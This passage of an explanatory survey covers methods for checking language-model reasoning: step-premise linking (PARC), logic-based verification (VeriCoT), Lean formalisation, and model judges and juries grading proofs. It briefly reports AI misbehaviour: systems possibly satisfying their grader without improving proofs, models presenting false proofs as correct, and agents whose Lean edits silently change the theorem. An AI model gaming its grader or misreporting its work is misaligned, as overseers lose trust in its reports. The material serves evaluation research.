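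The contest's usual marking standard is also strict about both errors. A rubric reproduced in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) awards seven points only for a complete and rigorous solution. A solution cannot receive even six points if it contains unjustified claims or omits the proof of a major component.

The other models in the AutoFyn test did worse, and the completeness of their proofs depended partly on the agent system. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. However, weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of 18 runs.

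Some faulty proofs also remained hard for models to detect. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold medal threshold. It received full marks on four problems but only one point each on Problems 3 and 6, although two evaluations by models had credited its proofs of both. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also found differences between automatic and human grades, which it treats as a possible sign that a system had learned to satisfy its grader without improving the proof.

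A system that solves all six problems can write difficult proofs without serious gaps, but this result is weak evidence of how often the two errors occur in everyday traces. IMO graders assess only the written solution, and under the rubric above it can earn full marks even if it includes earlier wrong attempts. The trace behind it could contain many false starts. Contest systems may also do far more work than a model does for an ordinary question. The Nemotron system generated about 707 million tokens to find its six proofs, and a panel of models helped select which ones to submit.

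Everyday questions also need a different kind of support. An olympiad problem states everything a solver may assume, apart from established mathematics. In the login example, more rigorous reasoning would not show whether the servers share a database, so the model would need to look for evidence or say that it did not know. IneqMath's 85.0% does not estimate how often everyday answers contain unsupported claims, because its gap judge requires justifications that most people would not want in a reply to an ordinary question.

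Research mathematics is closer to everyday use in that the person asking may not know whether a claim is true. In June 2026 the First Proof project published results from what Nature called the first test to use unseen research problems with mathematicians as the graders. Howlett, in *Scientific American*, described the models as useful but deeply flawed assistants.

MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark tests more directly whether models claim to have proved what they cannot support. Models are asked to try to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. One such statement is that there is a certain type of finite group in which two randomly chosen elements commute (give the same product in either order) with probability exactly 1/17. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so the judge only has to determine whether the model claimed to have a proof, changed the statement, admitted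 a limitation or rejected the statement.

In the August 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, GPT-6.1 Sol never presented a false statement as proved, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on the platform, sometimes did. This is much better than the models of 2025, which almost always presented their USAMO proofs as correct, whether or not they were. But BrokenArXiv uses only false statements, so it does not measure how often a model leaves gaps when it proves a true one.

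## Checking each step against its premises

Each of IneqMath's judges checks a whole solution for one kind of fault. A checker can instead take the steps one at a time and test whether the statements each step relies on are enough to establish it. Two methods from 2025 automate this. Premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC) keep the steps in ordinary language, and a language model checks each one against the earlier steps it depends on. *VeriCoT* translates the steps into logic so that a program can test the inferences, and it also searches for premises that the trace leaves out.

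### Natural Program, a forerunner

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) first asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to check complete solutions to six kinds of problem. Half of the solutions contained mistakes. The model approved 97% of the sound solutions but caught only 7% of the faulty ones, so its accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing. They suspected that the model was distracted, because most of the text before a given step is irrelevant to it.

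They therefore had the model write its solutions in a format called Natural Program. The model first numbers the facts in the question, then numbers its steps and lists beside each one the facts and earlier steps it uses. For each check, the checker receives only the step and the items listed beside it.

In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact. The checker rejected the step because that fact does not include the March figure. Ling and colleagues call this a grounding error, meaning that a step uses information missing from the premises it cites.

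Accuracy rose to 69% with this format. The checker now caught 54% of the faulty reasoning but approved only 85% of the sound solutions. Accuracy was 57% when the checker was given all the preceding text instead of the cited items, and 53% when it was given only the cited items but no worked example of a check. Removing irrelevant text therefore helped, but only when the prompt also included an example. The format made no difference on a task of joining the last letters of several words, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and there is nothing to remove.

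Natural Program lets a step use common knowledge without listing it. For example, a step can rely on November having 30 days, and the checker will flag the step if it uses 29 instead. The checker is worse at detecting when a model has misread the question. In one problem, Melanie started with 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the model had to work out how many pennies she has. It converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and the checker did not detect the mistake.

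### Linking steps to their premises

Natural Program works only on solutions written in its own format. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, removed this restriction by having a model identify each step's premises after the solution is written.

They define a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. A checker can verify the step from this set alone, but not if any member is removed. The question counts as step 0, so it can also be a premise. A step may have more than one such set. For instance, if step 4 repeats what step 2 established, a later step could rest on either.

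An invented example shows how the method works. Ana buys three boxes of 12 pencils and two packs of five pens, then gives away six pencils. How many items does she have left?

| Step | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Three boxes of 12 pencils make 38 pencils. | Question | Calculation error |
| 2. Two packs of five pens make 10 pens. | Question | Correct |
| 3. After giving away six, Ana has 32 pencils. | Question, step 1 | Accumulation error |
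| 4. So she has 32 + 10 = 42 items. | Steps 2 and 3 | Accumulation error |

The algorithm has three stages. First, a language model reads the question, the solution so far and the next step, and lists the premises of that step. The lists turn the solution into a graph that links each step to the steps it depends on.

Next, a model checks each step twice. First, it checks for calculation errors using only the step itself, which is enough to catch 3 × 12 = 38. Then it checks for faulty logic. For this check, the model is given the step, the question and the premises, and told to assume the premises are true. Step 3 passes both checks because 38 − 6 is 32.

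Finally, a program follows the links and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passed both checks but has a faulty premise. Step 3 depends on step 1 and step 4 depends on step 3, so the mistake in step 1 affects both. Step 2 comes after the mistake but does not depend on it, so it remains correct. Earlier methods usually discarded everything after the first mistake, which would have included step 2.

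Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking the model about each pair of steps separately. It often marked indirect premises, such as step 1 as a premise of step 4. On correct solutions to GSM8K problems, the share of GPT-4o's links that were right fell from 89% to 75%. The number of questions also grows with the square of the number of steps, so a trace of a thousand steps requires about 500,000 questions.

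### How well PARC finds errors

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from four collections of mathematics problems, including GSM8K and the harder MATH. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions. The dataset has 203 solutions with correct answers, 214 with wrong answers, and 190 that GPT-4o made from correct solutions by inserting an error and adjusting the later steps to match. Accumulation errors make up about half of the faulty steps.

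OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with o1-preview's labels, which appear to be mostly right.

The table gives the percentage of steps that each model classified correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. The models first judged each step using the whole solution so far, and then using only the premises they had identified themselves. "Original errors" combines faulty calculations and faulty logic, because models often confused the two.

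| Model | Text used | Correct steps | Original errors | Accumulation errors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole solution so far | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole solution so far | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 | 74.5 |

Most of GPT-4o's improvement was on accumulation errors, and the comparison probably exaggerates it. In the first condition, a single prompt defined accumulation errors but also instructed the model to focus only on whether the current step was valid, and to mark it correct unless it found a specific error. A model following those instructions could reasonably accept a valid step with a bad premise. In the second condition, the model did not have to recognise accumulation errors, because the program found them by following the links.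 The smaller rise for original errors, from 48.2% to 55.1%, is better evidence that removing irrelevant text helps GPT-4o notice mistakes.

GPT-4o lost little accuracy on the correct steps of these solutions, but its accuracy on fully correct solutions from the other three collections fell by about 7 to 9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on correct solutions to MATH problems fell much further, from 91% to 51%, and its overall accuracy on that collection also fell.

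On GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises that o1-preview had listed. Giving it o1-preview's list raised its accuracy on the wrong-answer solutions only from 65.2% to 67.0%, so most of its remaining mistakes must have come from judging the steps rather than finding the premises.

Inserted errors were easier to find than naturally occurring ones. Given only each step's premises, GPT-4o classified 86.7% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, but only 65.2% in solutions with naturally occurring errors. Inserted errors are convenient for testing because the researcher knows where they are, but a checker that does well on them may miss many of the mistakes models actually make.

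The models in these experiments date from 2024, and the solutions averaged only about seven steps. Other systems have since adopted the linking method, including the trace-diagnosis tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which uses GPT-5 to find the premises. There is still little evidence on how reliable the links would be in a trace of a thousand steps.

### Facts stated nowhere

PARC takes premises only from the question and earlier steps, so it is unclear how it should treat a step that asserts a new fact. By the formal definition, such a step has no premises, because no set of earlier steps can verify it, but in practice the result depends on the prompts.

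The prompt for labelling premises counted mathematical principles as part of the question, so a step can use a + b = b + a even if no earlier step states it. The prompt for checking logic instructed the model to look for "unsupported assumptions" and classify them as logical inconsistencies, along with invalid deductions and misreadings. An unsupported premise should therefore fail the check, but the results do not show how often this happened because unsupported premises have no label of their own.

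Such a premise could also pass under the same prompt, which instructed the model to mark a step as inconsistent if it contradicted its premises and as correct if it could be inferred from them. The claim about a shared database in the login example meets neither condition, so one model might reject it and another accept it.

Omitted premises are another problem. Suppose a trace says that Marin eats four apples a day, so he eats 120 in November. The step assumes that November has 30 days, which is neither in the question nor a principle of mathematics. PARC can accept or reject the step, but it cannot add the missing fact to the graph for a reader to examine.

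### Translating the steps into logic

VeriCoT does write out missing facts. Its main example asks whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. A document states that children qualify if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The trace has four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
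3. Any child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.
4. So Charlie qualifies in 2023.

A language model translates each step into a logical formula. It reuses terms from earlier formulas when possible and otherwise defines new ones, such as a term for a person's age in a given year. If the model cannot express the step after several attempts, the system labels the step "untranslatable".

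A solver program called Z3 then compares the formula with everything established so far. It works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If the established formulas cannot all be true when the new step is true, the step contradicts them. If they cannot all be true when the step is false, the step follows from them. Many steps neither contradict the established formulas nor follow from them, and for those the system searches for a premise.

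Step 1 does not follow at first, because nothing has been established before it. The language model finds the step's facts in the question and adds them as a premise, and the step then follows.

Step 2 becomes age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The system knows the year of Charlie's birth, but nothing so far connects years of birth with ages. The model therefore proposes a premise from common sense, that someone's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth:

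for all x and y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

The solver first checks that this premise does not contradict anything already established. It then substitutes Charlie and 2023 into it, which gives an age of at most 2023 − 2005 = 18, so step 2 follows.

Step 3 is a claim about every child, so facts about Charlie alone could not establish it. It follows from a stronger rule in the document, which covers everyone under 21. Without the document, the system should label the step "ungrounded". The method can catch overgeneralisations in this way because a claim about all cases needs a premise or an argument that covers all of them.

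Step 4 follows from what is already there. Had it said that Charlie did *not* qualify, the solver would have found a contradiction.

The study also says that the solver would report a contradiction if step 2 had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, but the formulas do not support this. Anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so the altered step is consistent with the premise about ages but does not follow from it. A contradiction would require another premise that sets a lower limit, such as that someone's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17. Without that premise, the step would probably be labelled ungrounded. The trace would fail either way, but a false claim would be mislabelled as one that only lacked evidence.

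In an optional last stage, a language model checks the premises that the search supplied. It checks whether a document supports the premises taken from it, and whether premises from common sense are acceptable in context.

Catching overgeneralisations depends heavily on the judge. If the search supplied the rule that one failed login page always means an outage, the solver would accept it, and only the judge could reject it.

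### How many traces pass

*VeriCoT* reports results on three sets of questions. ProofWriter contains small invented worlds with facts and rules, such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit." BioASQ contains biomedical questions about research abstracts, and SARA covers whether provisions of American tax law apply to a described situation. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet wherever it needed a language model. A trace passed only if every step did. All figures are percentages.

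| Questions | Correct answers, all traces | Passed without premise search | Passed with premise search | Correct answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 94.1 |
| BioASQ | 81.4 | 2.9 | 25.3 | 84.3 |
| SARA | 80.0 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 87.0 |

The low pass rates without premise search suggest that hardly any ordinary traces include every premise they need. Even in ProofWriter, where the prompt supplies the facts and rules, the system had to add premises such as "the mouse and tiger are different animals". A person would not normally write this down, but a solver allows two names to refer to the same thing unless a formula rules it out.

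The last column, which the study calls precision, gives the share of passing traces that reached the right *answer*, not the share with sound steps. On ProofWriter, the difference between 94.1% and 75.8% is large enough to show that a pass is informative. On BioASQ, the improvement is only three points and rests on about 86 passing traces, so it could be due to chance.

"Ungrounded" was the most common reason for failure. The study's interpretation is that models tend to generate too many assumptions. That is plausible, but a sound step also gets this label if the search fails to find the right premise. On ProofWriter, a third of all traces reached the correct answer but failed the check. Without human labels for the steps, there is no way to tell how many of those failures were false alarms.

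One ungrounded step from ProofWriter is certainly a fault. The model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist", but the prompt also includes the fact that the rabbit eats the dog, so the second claim is false as well as unsupported. VeriCoT labelled the step ungrounded instead of contradictory because it compares each step with the premises it has already extracted, and it had not yet extracted the fact about the rabbit. The model's answer did not depend on the false claim and was correct.

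Cautious wording can also make a trace fail. In a question about tax law, one step contained the words "there might be jurisdictional implications". The system could not translate it because its logic could not express possibility. Many good inductive steps would have the same problem, since they conclude that something is likely rather than certain. The study later used the failure labels to repair traces and train models.

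*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models. It had them write out the unstated assumptions behind each step, and checked each step before the model went on to the next. When the models used ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead, 55.0% of Gemini 2.5's steps and 37.7% of GPT-5-nano's on SARA failed the checks. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, the failure rates were 64.3% and 11.2%, although the models answered 99% and 100% of the questions correctly. Such different failure rates from models with nearly identical scores suggest that the check depends on how a model words its steps as well as on how well it reasons.

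LogicTrack scores each step on whether its premises are acceptable and whether its conclusion follows from them. For the second part, a step gets no credit if the solver refutes it, but some credit if the solver leaves it undecided, on the grounds that the step may be correct but too hard for the solver. This is lenient towards overgeneralisations, because a few cases that fit a general claim neither prove nor refute it.

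### What can go wrong behind a passing trace

A pass proves that the *formulas* for the steps follow from the formulas for the premises. The original trace may still be unsound because a formula mistranslates a sentence or because a premise is false.

Even a simple sentence can have two translations. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses the example "Every student read a book", which can mean that each student read some book, not necessarily the same one, or that there is one book that all of them read. The second reading is stronger, so a model that chose it by mistake could prove things the sentence does not support.

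To catch such mistakes, *FOL-Proof* derives formulas from a grammatical analysis done without a language model, then uses a solver to test whether the model's translation is equivalent to them. This can remove translations that the grammar does not allow, but if the grammar permits two readings, it cannot determine which one the writer meant.

A harder case appears in one of the traces that *VeriCoT* presents as verified. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The trace's premises include the following:

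- Only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) can pass through a hemichannel.
- Macromolecules are heavier than 1,000 daltons.
- Macromolecules can pass through Cx43 channels.
- Cx43 channels are hemichannels.

These conflict if a macromolecule meets a Cx43 channel, but no formula requires any macromolecules to exist. All the formulas can be true if there are none, so the solver reports no contradiction. A biologist reading the four premises would notice the problem at once.

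The final step of the same trace is that hemichannels can deliver drugs because Cx43 channels can. A reader could take this as a claim about hemichannels in general, which would overgeneralise from one type. The translation uses the weaker reading that *some* hemichannel can deliver drugs, so the solver never tested the possible overgeneralisation.

False premises are the other risk. In a trace about tax law, the search supplied the premise that a certain section of the statute covers anyone who performs agricultural labour, and labelled it common sense. The step passed because it followed once this premise was added, but a reader would need to look up the statute to know whether the section covers all farm workers.

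The judging stage should catch premises like this. When a language model judged the supplied premises, it accepted 87–96% of those taken from documents and 84–93% of those from common sense, with the lowest figure for common sense on tax law. It also judged about a fifth of the common-sense premises unnecessary. These figures reflect one model's judgement of another's output, and both could accept a plausible falsehood. The main benefit for a human reader is that the premises are written down, because it is easier to decide whether a statute covers all farm workers than to notice that an argument depends on that unstated premise.

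### Full formal proof

Mathematicians can check steps more strictly with a proof assistant such as Lean. Lean combines a programming language for writing theorems and proofs with a small core program that checks every inference. Each statement in a Lean proof must be an assumption of the theorem, an axiom or something already proved. A writer can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", but Lean then reports that the proof is incomplete.

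This rules out logical gaps and overgeneralisations inside the proof. It does not check claims about the world. Lean could verify that an outage follows if the servers in the login example share a failed database, but it could not verify that they share one.

Lean also checks only the theorem it receives, which may differ from the one the writer meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) A correct Lean version must specify that the set is not empty. Otherwise the statement is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur.

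A third version is true but does not establish that the function has a maximum. The theorem is that there is one point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. Reversing the order gives "for every y there is an x where the function is at least as large", which is true of any function because x can be the same point as y. Lean would accept a proof of this version. In a pilot study, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning.

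Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2, using feedback from Lean, translated 87.2% of them into code that Lean accepted as well formed. Two language models agreed that the code kept the meaning for only 57.7% of the statements. Human reviewers examined every rejected translation and confirmed that most were real errors, which made up 23.8% of all the statements.

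Feedback from Lean was partly responsible. It accounted for most of the improvement in producing well-formed code, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing until the error messages stop may end up with a different theorem from the one it started with.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. As the judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it made itself without tools. Other models then reviewed the newer models' 54 rejected translations and found only four real errors. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that as translators improve, an older judge becomes less reliable than the translators it checks.

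Even if the theorem is right, the proof in Lean may differ from the one the reader sees. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

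When the model was asked to translate the argument into Lean, it supplied the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. This verified the theorem but did not fix the written solution. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might well trust the written version.

The same mismatch occurs in research. OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time, together with a version in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. They argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem but not every intermediate claim in the paper, so readers still need to check the text. They do not say that the written proof is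 wrong.

Checking a written proof therefore requires a formal translation that matches each step as well as the theorem. *FaithSieve* (2026) attempts this by translating individual steps into Lean statements. A language model then scores each translation on several points, including whether it involves the same mathematical objects, whether the implication runs in the same direction and whether the statement is trivial. A translation counts as faithful only if its total score and all its critical scores are high enough. Lean can check whether the translated step is valid, but a language model still has to judge whether the translation matches the written step.

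## Language models as judges of reasoning steps

Formal checkers such as VeriCoT still need a language model to translate the steps and approve some of the premises. A simpler approach is to ask a model directly whether each step is sound. Such a step judge can work on any subject written in ordinary language, but no proof supports its verdict.

### What a step judge sees and returns

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for one such judge. The judge receives the problem, the trace with its steps numbered, and the final response. It returns a list of defects, each with the steps involved, an explanation, a supporting quotation, the correct value if there is one, and a severity from "neutral" to "fatal".

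The instructions are meant to prevent vague criticism. The judge must check whether each comment could apply unchanged to a different problem, rate its specificity from 1 to 5, and drop it if the rating is below 4. "The reasoning makes unsupported assumptions" would be too vague to pass. For step 2 of the login example, the judge would need to write something like "The claim that all the servers share one database is unsupported, because there is nothing about databases in the log".

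The judge must also flag every later step that depends on an error, with the same severity. One unsupported premise can therefore lead to many flagged steps. Unlike PARC, the judge does not separate the original mistake from the accumulation errors that follow from it.

In one olympiad solution, a model relied on a claim about the equation rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0. It stated that every root other than 1 has an absolute value below 1, but had shown only that no other root has an absolute value of exactly 1. A judge flagged the claim as fatal and gave a counterexample. When k = 2, the left side is r² + r − 2, or (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root. (The claim is in fact wrong for every k above 1. If r is not 1 and its absolute value is at most 1, its first k powers cannot add up to k.)

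### Process reward models

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model instructed to assess reasoning steps, while a process reward model is trained specifically to score them. A process reward model typically gives each step a number without an explanation. Developers use these numbers to choose between solutions or as rewards in further training.

The first process reward models, from 2022 and 2023, learned from steps that people had labelled as right or wrong. Such labels are slow to produce, so Math-Shepherd generated them automatically by having a model finish each solution several times from a given step and checking how often the model reached the right answer. This measures what Lee and Hockenmaier call utility, so a step that asserts an unsupported premise can earn a good label if it tends to lead to the right answer.

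Wang and colleagues report that the strongest process reward models scored between 35 and 60 on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems with human labels for every step. GPT-5 scored 85.8 with a simple prompt. These are balanced F1 scores, which combine the share of faulty steps a judge catches with the share of sound steps it accepts, and are low if either share is low. The scores do not separate kinds of error, so they do not measure how well either type of judge detects a missing premise.

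*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* used two process reward models, including Math-Shepherd, to choose the best of 16 gradings of the same proof. Neither consistently did better than taking the most common grade, though this was an unusual test for models built to score solutions.

### Filling in a missing rule

A judge may accept a step because it supplies the missing premise itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, found an example in a set of logic puzzles where each step of a solution must list the facts, rules and earlier steps it uses. One puzzle included these statements, shown here in shortened form:

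- Fact 2: Dispensers.
- Rule 5: If Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled.

The model QwQ-32B established "Operational" in its first step. In its second, it concluded "Controlled", citing only the first step and Fact 2. That conclusion does not follow from the two cited statements, because both could be true while "Controlled" was false. It needs Rule 5 as well.

A formal verifier rejected the step, which did not cite Rule 5, but the language model judges accepted it. They also accepted another model's solution that did cite the rule, so their verdicts did not distinguish the complete argument from the incomplete one. Wu and colleagues conclude that judges tend to fill in missing rules when a conclusion is plausible.

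In this case the puzzle included the missing rule, so the omitted premise was true and a generous reader might also have accepted the step. Filling in a missing premise would do more harm when nothing supports it. A judge that assumed the servers share a database would fail to flag that the model had no evidence for this. The study does not report how often judges fill in either kind of premise.

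Judges can also be too strict. Another solution combined three statements in a single step to conclude that infection is impossible: either A or B holds, A rules out infection, and B rules out infection. The verifier accepted this step, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected it when acting as a judge.

Like VeriCoT, the verifier uses a language model to translate the steps and a program to test the inferences, in this case the theorem prover Prover9. The table shows the percentage of the time each method agreed with human labels.

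| Method | Individual steps | Whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, thinking on | 87.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prover9 | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with Prover9 | 98.8 | 95.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the two uses of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without thinking. It agreed with people on 21.5 percentage points more steps when it only translated the steps and Prover9 did the inference than when it judged them itself. The judges did worse even though they had reference solutions, which the verifier did not need.

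The gap would probably be smaller outside these puzzles. Wu and colleagues generated the puzzles from logical formulas, so the sentences are easy to translate back into formulas, and the human annotators applied the same strict standard as Prover9. The figures also don't separate faulty steps that a judge accepted from sound steps that it rejected.

### Treating a false claim as an omission

Ordinary mathematical proofs are harder to translate, so researchers often have language models grade them directly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compares such graders with experts on 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each marked out of seven. The best system, ProofGrader, has o3 grade a proof five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, then takes the median.

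ProofGrader's scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It scored 10.8% of proofs at least two points too high and 12.2% at least two points too low. Ma and colleagues examined 50 of the solutions with large disagreements to find out why.

ProofGrader tends to give partial credit to proofs that rely on false general claims, as if they lacked only a justification. But adding a justification can fix a proof only if the unproven claim is true. In one proof, for example, DeepSeek-R1 relied on the claim that an expression f(s, t) is never negative. The claim has counterexamples, so the whole argument fails.

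ProofGrader also gave too much credit to solutions that looked sophisticated. Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument around a "height function" but never checked that certain paths do not cross, as the argument required. In an extreme case, o3 graded a proof without a reference solution or marking scheme, called it essentially correct and gave it seven points. When given both, it found that a crucial inequality fails for some values and gave the same proof one point.

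Some of the reasons ProofGrader marked proofs too low would matter more in a reasoning trace than in a written solution. It heavily penalised wrong attempts that a model had abandoned before finding a valid proof, and a long trace may contain many of these. It also sometimes rejected long stretches of a good argument because of one mislabelled point or one missing trivial step.

The comparison with experts may overstate ProofGrader's accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes that both ProofGrader and the experts used, and the experts could consult an AI-generated judgement while grading. When o3 used a newly generated scheme instead, its average error rose from 0.96 points to about 1.2.

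### When marking schemes encourage pattern matching

A marking scheme lists the parts of a correct proof, such as "Proves that M is the circumcentre of triangle AFP", and the points each is worth. A grader may then look for matching phrases without checking that the proof establishes the claim.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* describes a faulty geometry solution that experts gave two points out of seven. Kimi K2.5 graded it 16 times without any help and gave an average of 1.94. It flagged the unproved assertion that one shape was a trapezoid and the false claim that another was a rectangle. When given a reference solution and marking scheme, it gave full marks all 16 times. It awarded the points for the circumcentre because the solution presented that result as proved, although the proof depended on the steps the model had previously found faulty.

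The table shows the average difference from the experts' marks on 48 solutions, in points.

| Grader | Without help | With reference and scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking on | 2.15 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.06 | 1.62 |
| GPT-5 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.88 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.70 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o | 2.14 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.44 | 3.07 |

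The study's explanation is that small graders mark each item on the scheme separately, whereas larger ones detect when an early mistake undermines later steps. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro also marked items separately, although the scheme helped it overall. One solution defined a graph incorrectly and then applied a theorem to it. Gemini deducted points for the definition but gave full credit for the later steps, which were accumulation errors. Its marks averaged 5.25, while the experts gave zero.

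The choice of solutions probably exaggerated the problem. The researchers created all 48 by inserting errors into correct reference solutions, so the faulty proofs kept the structure and vocabulary that the marking scheme describes. Ma and colleagues instead collected proofs written by models, and a marking scheme helped every grader they tested on those proofs, including GPT-4o. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the olympiad study, also graded them more accurately with a scheme. Marking schemes therefore seem riskiest when a faulty proof closely resembles the correct one.

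### Better instructions, repeated grading and training

To make judging more reliable, IneqMath gives each judge a single type of fault to look for, and other papers limit what the judge sees to a step's premises. The table shows the effect of some other remedies on the average error, in points out of seven. The first four rows come from Ma and colleagues, and the last comes from the olympiad study, which used different proofs.

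| Remedy | Grader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a reference solution and marking scheme | o3 | 1.68 | 0.96 |
| Taking the median of five gradings | o3 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Listing errors first, then giving a mark | o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| Listing errors first, then giving a mark | o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Arguing for every possible mark | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.68 | 1.28 |

Repeating the grading helps little if the model makes the same mistake every time. In the olympiad study, Gemini's 16 gradings agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, so taking the most common mark could not remove its leniency. The researchers had also chosen a setting that makes a model's outputs vary little between runs, which limited how much taking the most common mark could help.

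An alternative method, MABGrader, has the model write the strongest case it can for each mark from zero to seven. The same model then rates how well these arguments hold up, and an algorithm decides which ones it should rate again. With this method, Gemini gave marks that were 0.34 points too high on average, compared with 1.38 when it took the most common mark from 16 gradings.

Most of MABGrader's benefit seems to come from arguing for every possible mark rather than from its algorithm. Qwen3.5-27B did almost as well when it simply rated each argument five times. MABGrader also chooses the lowest mark when several tie, which favours strictness. With MABGrader, Qwen3.5-27B went from marking 1.81 points too high on average to 0.98 too low. Strictness suits a test set made by inserting errors, but it could penalise sound proofs elsewhere.

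Training can also reduce leniency. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on proofs into which Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted errors. On Ma and colleagues' proofs, this reduced the average excess in the model's marks from 1.11 points to 0.15 when it had a marking scheme, and from 1.98 to 0.93 when it didn't, so it still relied heavily on having the solution.

### Juries of models

In Wang and colleagues' Reasoning Jury, several judges each list the defects they find without seeing the others' lists. In one version, another model then reads the trace and merges the lists. In the other, the judges debate their findings under a moderator that cannot see the problem or the trace, so that the moderator has less opportunity to favour its own view.

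The table shows balanced F1 scores on Hard2Verify after a debate.

| Jury | Best member alone | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three others | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same jury without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five small or medium open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, three runs | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, three runs | 60.7 | 72.5 |

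A jury, which combines the errors listed by several judges, barely improved results for GPT-5.4 but greatly improved them for weaker judges. The gain came mainly from catching more errors. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 alone found only 63% of the faulty steps, although 82% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Different judges noticed different errors, so the jury caught many that a single judge missed.

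Debate itself mattered less, since flagging every step that any judge had flagged achieved most of the improvement and did better than debate in two of the six juries. Requiring a majority to agree on a step worked badly because judges often flagged different steps. Debate also removes duplicates and resolves contradictions, which makes the result easier to use, but the scores do not reflect this.

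The jury of three GPT-OSS-120B runs also cost less, at $12.35 to check all 200 solutions with debate, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Claude Opus 4.6, although the jury used more than seven times as many tokens.

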